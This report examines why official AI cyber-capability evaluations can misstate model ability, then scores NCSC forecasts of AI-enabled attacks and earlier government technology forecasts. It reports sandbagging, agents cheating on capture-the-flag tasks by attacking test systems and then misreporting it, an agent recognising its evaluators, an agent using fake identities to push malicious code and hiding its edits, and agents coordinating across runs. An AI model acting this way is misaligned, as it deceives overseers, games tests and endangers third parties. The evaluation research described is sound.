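An agent uses up tokens as it works, so the tester's token budget limits how long it can keep trying. Until late 2025, a larger budget helped little because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

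Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over 4.6 doublings. An agency that flags every model above 20% would clear this one if it tested with 2 million tokens and flag it if it tested with 50 million.

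Scores on cyber ranges also rise with the computing used during the attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Performance rose log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same amount, and it didn't level off. If a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, it should complete about 13 with 32 million. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens and thought that most would probably have improved with more.

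AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extended the work to other subjects.

| Test | Token budget | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon at 80% success, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 2 hours to 14 hours |
| The same, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
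| Mathematics and academic questions | Up to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

The gains seem to be largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. A model that answers a medical question gets no such feedback. According to the March article, results from METR suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks, so a correction that works for cyber scores shouldn't be applied to all scores.

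A fixed token budget understates capability most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task needs about 40 million, and a cap of 10 million would stop the agent a quarter of the way through. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that current models couldn't carry out the attack.

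The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at the low budget, it was doubling about every 2.9 months at the high one. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the rest. When AISI described its test suite in May, the longest task took an expert 12 hours, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

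AISI's remedy is to test each model at several token budgets and report the score at each one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a minimum. Cost is a weak reason to skip this on short tasks. In the March study, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model.

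A fair objection to testing with very large budgets is that a capability nobody can afford to use isn't much of a threat. Irregular addresses this by reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that were already hopeless. It has to be recalculated whenever prices fall.

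Tokens are only one part of elicitation. Two weeks' work on a scaffold once raised a model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points, and in guidance completed in July 2026, AISI and its partner institutes tell evaluators to keep refining their set-up in this way. But a team that adjusts its scaffold until the model passes a particular set of tasks may get a score the model can't repeat on new ones, so it should adjust the scaffold on one set and score the model on another.

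### Refusals and early versions

Refusals also make scores too low. Testing with the developer's safety filters off doesn't remove all of the error, because the filters are separate from the model's training, which may still lead it to refuse.

An early version can do worse than the model the public eventually gets. AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in late 2024. Raconteur reports that o1 had "several unique reliability and tooling problems" and did worse than an older OpenAI model on general reasoning and coding. Reasoning models like o1 turned out to be the start of the faster growth that AISI later measured, but an official could easily have concluded from these results that such models were disappointing.

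The best evidence on the size of the error from testing an earlier version of a model is that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower after an earlier one had failed. Retesting the final model would solve the problem, but a company may launch it within days. Testers should at least state which version they used.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could train a model to do this. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it to, if it can tell that it is being tested and that a high score on a dangerous task would lead people to restrict it.

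Nobody can reliably estimate the size of this error, because successful sandbagging looks just like inability. In December 2025 AISI published an "auditing game" that compared ten detection methods. One team hid sandbagging and another looked for it. AISI has also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even while their average scores rise. An agency that treated every such drop as sandbagging would raise many false alarms.

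Further training is a more promising check. If a model already has the skill for a task, training it on a few correct examples may be enough to restore its performance, whereas a model that lacks the skill would need many more. AISI often can't train the models it tests, so developers would have to run this check themselves or give the institute more access.

Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently because of what it learned.

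### Leaked questions and simplified tests

If test questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. This is called contamination. Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but 20 of the questions have leaked and it remembers their answers. It will get those 20 right and half of the other 80, and score 60% instead of 50%.

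The size of the error in official tests is hard to establish. For example, the difference between DeepSeek's self-reported results and CAISI's could come entirely from the choice of tests. Evaluators mostly try to prevent leaks by keeping their tasks private, and the Canadian institute gives contamination as one reason for withholding some details, as AISI notes.

A test can also be simpler than the work it represents. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model that completes a task has certainly shown that it can do it, but that it's unclear how far that capability carries over to other settings. If a model correctly answers 60% of a random sample of cyber questions, testers can predict its score on more questions from the same source, but not how often it would break into a bank's systems.

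AI systems can score much higher on tidy tasks than on real ones. In late 2025, they scored nearly 50% on well-specified professional tasks but 2.5% on whole freelance projects. The two studies used different kinds of work, so the gap can't be attributed to simplification alone. For cyber attacks, AISI has responded by building harder ranges.

### Cheating

Agents can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

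In the July 2026 study, five models each attempted capture-the-flag tasks with a stated scope and rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and every action, and marked any attempt to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating over 475 runs per model.

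| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for GPT-5.4 and slightly less for Mythos Preview. So the difference between those two is probably real, but the difference between the two Anthropic models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that how a developer trains its models matters more.

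These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. In the worst case, every detected attempt would have turned a failure into a success, and GPT-5.4's score would be 14.1 points too high. Many attempts fail, and some of the runs might have succeeded without cheating. But the monitoring model misses some attempts. If it caught 80% of them, GPT-5.4's true rate of attempted cheating would be nearly 18%.

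The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking the computer that ran the test and probing the testing software for the answer. In one run, AISI had misconfigured the task so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences.

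Some of these shortcuts take real cyber skill. A criminal has no reason to follow a tester's rules, and security officials ought to know if a model can break into the testing system. But the test wasn't designed to measure that ability, and a model that copies a published solution has shown very little. If the evaluator counts every run that used a shortcut as a failure, the score may end up too low, because the model might have solved the task without one.

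Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't work well. Models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes. It says it knows of no successful cheating in its published results, though its reviewers could have missed some.

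American officials have had the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes a tool that CAISI built to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. AISI says that cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking transcripts takes time, and evaluators will have less of it if companies release models faster, just as agents are working for longer.

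### When a model passes everything

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. The score may be accurate, but it is only a lower bound on what the models can do. If a model solves 100 tasks out of 100, a tester can be fairly sure that it would solve at least 97% of similar tasks, but can't tell from this result how it would do on harder ones. Two models with perfect scores might also differ greatly in ability, just as a child and a professor might both get full marks on a spelling test.

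Saturation makes an official trend line flatten even if progress is speeding up. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. The score rises less in the second year, but the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of four in the first.

Harder tests are the lasting remedy, but they take a long time to build, and the newer models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI ran it on them. In the meantime, an evaluator can make an old test harder by restricting the model, as AISI did with its 2.5-million-token cap. AISI then has to choose between a score it can compare over time and one that is close to the model's full capability.

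### Which models get tested

All these errors concern models that a government can test. AISI said in 2024 that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It can test them only if the companies agree, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it the power to demand access would take legislation. The American framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

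Company consent affects whether a test happens, when it happens and how thorough it is. For example, AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of one part of the cheating study. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill could also be tempted to go easy on them. There is little sign of this so far, since AISI has named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in some very unflattering reports.

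Official figures probably understate the frontier, because companies have stronger models than the ones governments have seen. Paubox (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a security incident in July 2026 to its models, including a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company uses a model internally for four months before officials can test it, and time horizons double every 4.7 months, the official figure will be too low by a factor of about 1.8 when the test begins. AISI doesn't appear to want to compel developers, since its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them.

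### The cost of realism

To find out what a capable attacker could do with a model, AISI gave agents in its cyber tests access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models that compared an old cyber range with a new one. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

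Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

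On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents the connection so that they could download tools, which means they hadn't escaped from a sandbox. It hadn't told them to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The error is only a partial explanation, because some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions.

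The incident also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so their runs were not independent. If one agent finds a way in and tells nine others, ten successes are closer to one observation than to ten, and the usual margins of error are far too small. For the same reason, nine runs out of 43 does not imply a 21% chance that Mythos 5 will do this again.

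AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and later tests haven't settled how much that matters. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test. But in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

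The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations while they ran and changed how it designed them. Monitoring may become less protective, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

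### Testing offline

Cutting off an agent's internet access entirely would make some results more trustworthy. The agent couldn't look up a published solution or leave notes for the next run, and every attempt would start from the same conditions. Other institutes could also repeat the test a year later without worrying that the internet had changed.

A score from a sandboxed test would probably understate what an attacker could do, because real attackers can download tools, read about newly discovered flaws and write to a company's staff. Testers can make up for some of this by putting tools and saved web pages inside the sandbox, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need. They can also simulate employees for the agent to deceive, though a simulated employee's response is weak evidence of how a real one would respond.

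A misconfiguration can make a supposedly offline test unsafe. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one respect this is worse than a test that is openly connected, because an agent that believes its instructions has reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

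AISI has restricted internet access instead of banning it completely, which should keep its tests more realistic than a ban would. But the change makes earlier and later results harder to compare. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before the incident, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, after it had tightened the controls. If the new limits lower scores, comparing the two periods will understate how much models improved in 2026. AISI could estimate the effect by rerunning an older model under the new rules, on a range it had already attempted under the old ones.

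## Official forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks compared with events

Even a realistic test network can't show when criminals will start using the same skills on real hospitals and banks, so officials also need forecasts. NCSC has published three on AI and cyber attacks: *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025 and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, in November 2026. They are a rare chance to check a government's AI forecasts, because NCSC uses defined probability terms and usually gives a date. Few of its judgements have been wrong so far, but the safest ones gave officials very little information, and the most important one has held up only if read strictly.

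### What "unlikely" means in numbers

NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge and public sources. Like other British intelligence analysts, they use a fixed scale called the probability yardstick. The minister Pat McFadden called the 2025 report a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
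| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On this scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 30%. Readers who don't look that up can wrongly dismiss a serious risk. A 30% chance of flooding by the end of next year, for example, would be reason enough for a hospital to move its generators upstairs.

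The stated probability of a forecast also changes as people repeat it. In June 2026 NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in the old technology of Britain's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, by the defence think tank RUSI, reports this as "likely", which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. In November NCSC itself strengthened the forecast. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gives no probability.

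### The record so far

| Judgement | Probability | Deadline | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" | None (an assumption) | January 2026 | Faster progress, but nothing that clearly met NCSC's definition | Held on paper |
| 2024: attackers keep using AI for phishing, research on targets and coding | 95–100% | 2025 "and beyond" | They did | Right |
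| 2024: "more advanced uses" appear before 2025 | 25–35% | End of 2024 | No well-documented public case | Apparently right |
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | January 2026 | Nobody can isolate AI's effect | No verdict |
| 2025: AI improves existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of attack | 80–90% | 2027 | NCSC has seen attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses with AI | Right so far |
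| 2025: AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws | 95–100% | 2027 | It did | Right |
| 2025: more states and criminals get AI tools for intrusion | 80–90% | 2027 | Both use the same AI attack software | Right |
| 2025: skilled attackers use AI automation for "evasion and scalability" | 80–90% | 2027 | They use it for scale, but the common tools are easy to detect | Half right so far |
| 2025: critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | 40–50% | 2027 | NCSC named no measure of vulnerability | No verdict |
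| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 25–35% | "To 2027" | Largely automated attacks | Right so far, on a strict reading |

Several of these verdicts depend on what NCSC has since published about attacks, so NCSC is partly assessing its own forecasts. It still deserves credit for its judgement about existing techniques, which was useful and not obvious. An organisation that accepted that judgement would have spent its money on installing updates and replacing weak passwords instead of preparing for new kinds of attack, and the evidence so far suggests that this would have been the right choice.

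The 2024 assumption is harder to defend. NCSC's glossary defines transformative AI by its impact on society and gives human-level general intelligence as an example. By that standard, no clear breakthrough came before January 2026. But cyber capability had begun growing faster in late 2024, and Mythos Preview arrived three months after the period ended. NCSC had said that the assumption should be "kept under review" because a breakthrough could affect the development of malware. Under its definition, however, models could become much better at hacking without triggering the review. NCSC was more modest in its 2025 assessment, where it wrote that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55–75%.

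The most prominent judgement of 2024, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, can't be checked because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The official counts don't help much either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that NCSC's previous annual review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, and that Horne described the number as "fairly steady" in April 2026. The latest review, for the year to August 2026, counted 80, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. That 61% fall doesn't fit Horne's description, so the two figures may not count the same things.

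In 2024 the NCSC also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. Anyone who applied this rule to the incident counts in November 2026 would have concluded that attackers had not harnessed AI, even though AI-assisted attacks were rising.

The 2024 assessment also contradicts itself about novices. In the text, NCSC judged it "highly likely" that any help with malware and exploits would be limited to attackers who were already capable, but the table lists "moderate uplift" for novices with those same tools and only "minimal uplift" for organised criminals. NCSC could therefore have cited either the text or the table as a correct forecast, depending on what happened.

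### Did people stay in the loop?

NCSC judged in May 2025 that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to remain in the loop. Attackers came fairly close to such automation within months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

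Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. That included moving between computers inside a network, where NCSC had expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in the two years to January 2026. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers still had to check its work.

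People were still involved, as NCSC expected, but that is much less reassuring than it might seem. If a team's working hours limit how many organisations it can attack, and AI does 85% of the work, the same team can attack six to seven times as many. An official who read that skilled people would still be necessary could easily have assumed that a shortage of them would keep the number of attacks down.

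By the end of 2026, each part of the attack NCSC had described had happened somewhere, though no public case combined them all. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, so these intrusions were highly automated but hardly advanced. AISI's Zero Energy result was both automated and fairly advanced, but the network was simulated.

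Real attackers have adopted "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for authorised security tests that lets AI agents carry out an attack. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. NCSC found that these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people do, and cost little to run. It also found that they exploit only known weaknesses, so it is doubtful that these attacks count as "advanced" either.

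NCSC's forecast is hard to judge conclusively because its wording is ambiguous. It called the *development* of such attacks unlikely, which could mean building a system capable of one or using one on a real victim. Zero Energy comes close to disproving the forecast on the first reading, but the forecast still holds on the second. "To 2027" could also mean until the start or the end of that year, and a year is a long time at the pace AISI has measured.

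### How safe judgements earn a good score

Six of the judgements have a probability and at least a provisional outcome, so they can be given a Brier score. The calculation uses the midpoint of each range on the yardstick, so "almost certain" counts as 97.5%.

| Judgement | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep using AI | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Advanced uses before 2025 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
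| AI improves existing techniques, not new ones | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| AI helps exploit known flaws | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| AI tools spread to more attackers | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |

NCSC's Brier score is about 0.04, much better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. If investigators discovered that a fully automated attack of the kind NCSC described had already happened, the last squared gap would rise from 0.09 to 0.49 and the Brier score to 0.10. That score would still look good, even though NCSC had rated the attack less likely than not, and this was the question that mattered most to defenders. Ten more "almost certain" judgements that came true would bring the score back to 0.04 without correcting that mistake.

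A forecast that something will almost certainly increase is hard to get wrong, because any increase makes it correct. If criminals carried out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks this year, NCSC would be right whether they carried out 1,001 or 50,000 next year. A hospital deciding how many security staff to hire needs to know which to expect. Most officials in 2025 also already believed that attackers would use AI more, and raising somebody's confidence from 95% to 97.5% is unlikely to change any decision.

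NCSC took a greater risk of being wrong when it called automated attacks "unlikely", which made the judgement more useful. It would have been more useful still if NCSC had given a number, such as the chance that AI would do at least 80% of the work in a real attack by the end of 2025. Six related judgements are far too few to show whether NCSC is well calibrated.

### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

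In June 2026 NCSC joined the other cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, in a much bolder forecast. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, was published on 22 June, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

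Defence changed before attacks did. Software makers issued security updates at record rates over the summer, but Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Martin reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. An official who checked at either point might have concluded that the Five Eyes warning was a false alarm.

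On 24 November NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. This may be consistent with what the experts had seen three weeks earlier. The AI tools were exploiting old weaknesses, while software makers were fixing large numbers of mostly newly discovered flaws. AI-assisted attacks could also have replaced some ordinary ones without changing the total.

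NCSC gave no figure for the rise, and part of it could come from better detection. The current frameworks are "noisy", meaning they leave obvious traces, so analysts will find more cases once they know what to look for. If the tools were quieter, analysts would find fewer cases, and NCSC could record a fall while attacks were increasing.

On this evidence, the rise began about five months after Mythos Preview's limited release in April and a little over two months after the Five Eyes warning. The public learned about it nearly three months after it began. NCSC attributes the growth largely to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so attackers needed a good enough model that was easy to get, and software to run it, rather than the best model. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, shortly before the rise, but NCSC doesn't name the models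 involved, and the timing could be a coincidence.

Defenders benefit from those months only if they act before the harm appears in the statistics. Record levels of patching also create a risk, because attackers can study an update to find the flaw in the old version. If 90% of organisations install the update within a week, the other 10% are easier to attack than they were before anyone found the flaw.

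### The forecasts to 2028

Much of NCSC's view has stayed the same since 2024. In its annual review, it expects AI to improve existing tactics more than it uncovers new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. The main change is that NCSC now forecasts a particular kind of event. In 2024 it judged that AI would "likely contribute" to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), it now considers a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure using AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028.

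This is easier to check than a forecast that a threat will grow, but the deadline is unclear. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) takes "by 2028" to mean before 2028 begins, less than 14 months after NCSC published the forecast, but the "two years" in NCSC's own headline run until November 2028. "AI-powered" is also vague. It could mean malware that queries a language model while it runs, or any malware written with help from a coding assistant. Nearly all new malware may soon meet the broader definition.

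The forecast is also less dramatic than the headlines because a single case would fulfil it. Suppose criminals carry out ten ransomware attacks a year on British infrastructure, and each has a one in ten chance of involving AI-powered malware. Over two years, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The NCSC could therefore be right even if nine in ten attacks used no AI-powered malware.

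Checking a forecast against an attack also requires establishing that AI was involved. In October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators and thawed the food, and similar attacks affected Britain. Horne said this wasn't an AI attack, though it could easily have been counted as one. The French systems were out of date and connected directly to the internet with default passwords.

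NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. This forecast will be hard to prove wrong, because NCSC had already judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI to research victims, look for flaws and write basic malware, and it didn't explain how much more use would count as routine.

NCSC has been less consistent about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued in September that AI would help attackers more for now. His reasons were that an attacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit worked, and that a defending agent's mistake can shut down the company it is protecting. In its annual review, NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, who control their own networks, but adds that this depends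 on investment. Both forecasts could be right, since Chismon was writing about the short term, but neither specifies a date.

In December, NCSC forecast that open models will likely (55–75% probability) reach cyber capability comparable to that of the newest closed models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This forecast should be easier to check because it has a date and a probability. AISI could test it by running the best open model on Zero Energy at the end of 2027.

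## The record of earlier government technology forecasts

NCSC has made too few scorable judgements about AI to show how good its forecasts are. But governments have been forecasting technology since the 1940s, and researchers have checked thousands of forecasts, many of them official. The reported success rates range from 14% to over 80%, mostly because the studies define success differently. The studies largely agree that computing is easier to forecast than most other technologies, and most find that forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. Famous failures are more useful for understanding why officials go wrong, and in several of them officials had measured conditions at the time fairly well.

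### Forecasts checked in bulk

Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried out one of the largest checks in 2012 for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The team judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and found the evidence to settle 1,055.

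Forecasts made with six of the eight methods Mullins compared did significantly better than random guessing, and those that extrapolated numerical trends did best. But beating random guessing is a weak test, and it is hard to define a random guess about when a technology will arrive. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doesn't find the study's version convincing. More than half of the 2,279 forecasts were never judged right or wrong. If half of the 1,055 that were judged were right, the share of all the forecasts that were right could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

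An earlier round of the same project had determined whether 310 forecasts came true. Its main findings match those of *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Fye, Mullins and colleagues. That article counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

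Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so shifting every date in the same direction wouldn't have improved them. Forecasts in government documents took more interpretation to score than those from other sources, but had similar success rates.

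*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found much higher accuracy. Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, with partial credit for statements that were partly true. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

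These results are a weak guide to how accurate governments are. The statements came from a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and a US Army project, and only the Army project was official. The scoring was also generous. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had shown in tests that a system worked, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. One statement was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Other statements contradicted each other. One source forecast electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another forecast none on any aircraft or ground vehicle, so one of them was bound to score well.

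Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that arrived unpredicted. This gap is more serious, because a defence ministry would worry most about those misses.

*Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (Lyons, Chait and Valdes, 2009) reports that about a quarter of the predictions in the US Army's 1992 STAR 21 study were right on target after 15 years. The study was right about the speed of computers, too optimistic about electromagnetic guns and too cautious about computer memory. It did not anticipate the impact of the internet or the spread of wireless technology and personal devices.

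Lyons and colleagues still consider STAR 21 useful, because it taught senior officers about science and made the Army's research budget requests more credible. The budget benefit is also a reason to be wary of such studies, because people who commission a forecast that helps them win funding have little reason to check later whether it was right.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

The longest official record comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. It uses the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without a meeting in which the most senior or talkative person dominates. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the late 1940s, and *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment with it. The OECD tried a variant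 with its panel on adult skills.

Suppose an organiser asks nine experts when a vaccine will be available, and they answer 2030, 2032, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2045 and 2060. The median is 2036, and the middle half of the answers runs from 2033 to 2041. The organiser sends these figures to all the experts and repeats the question. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of this procedure with four questionnaires, in which experts outside the middle range have to defend or reconsider their answers. If the expert who said 2060 moves to 2045 and the one who said 2030 moves to 2033, the median stays at 2036 and the answers span 13 years instead of 30, although the experts may have learned nothing new about the vaccine.

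Japan normally questions its experts in two rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that repeating the questions narrowed the spread of answers on about half of the topics. On about a fifth, the predicted date moved two or three years later. The study measured agreement among the experts, which is useful to an official only if what they agree on is true.

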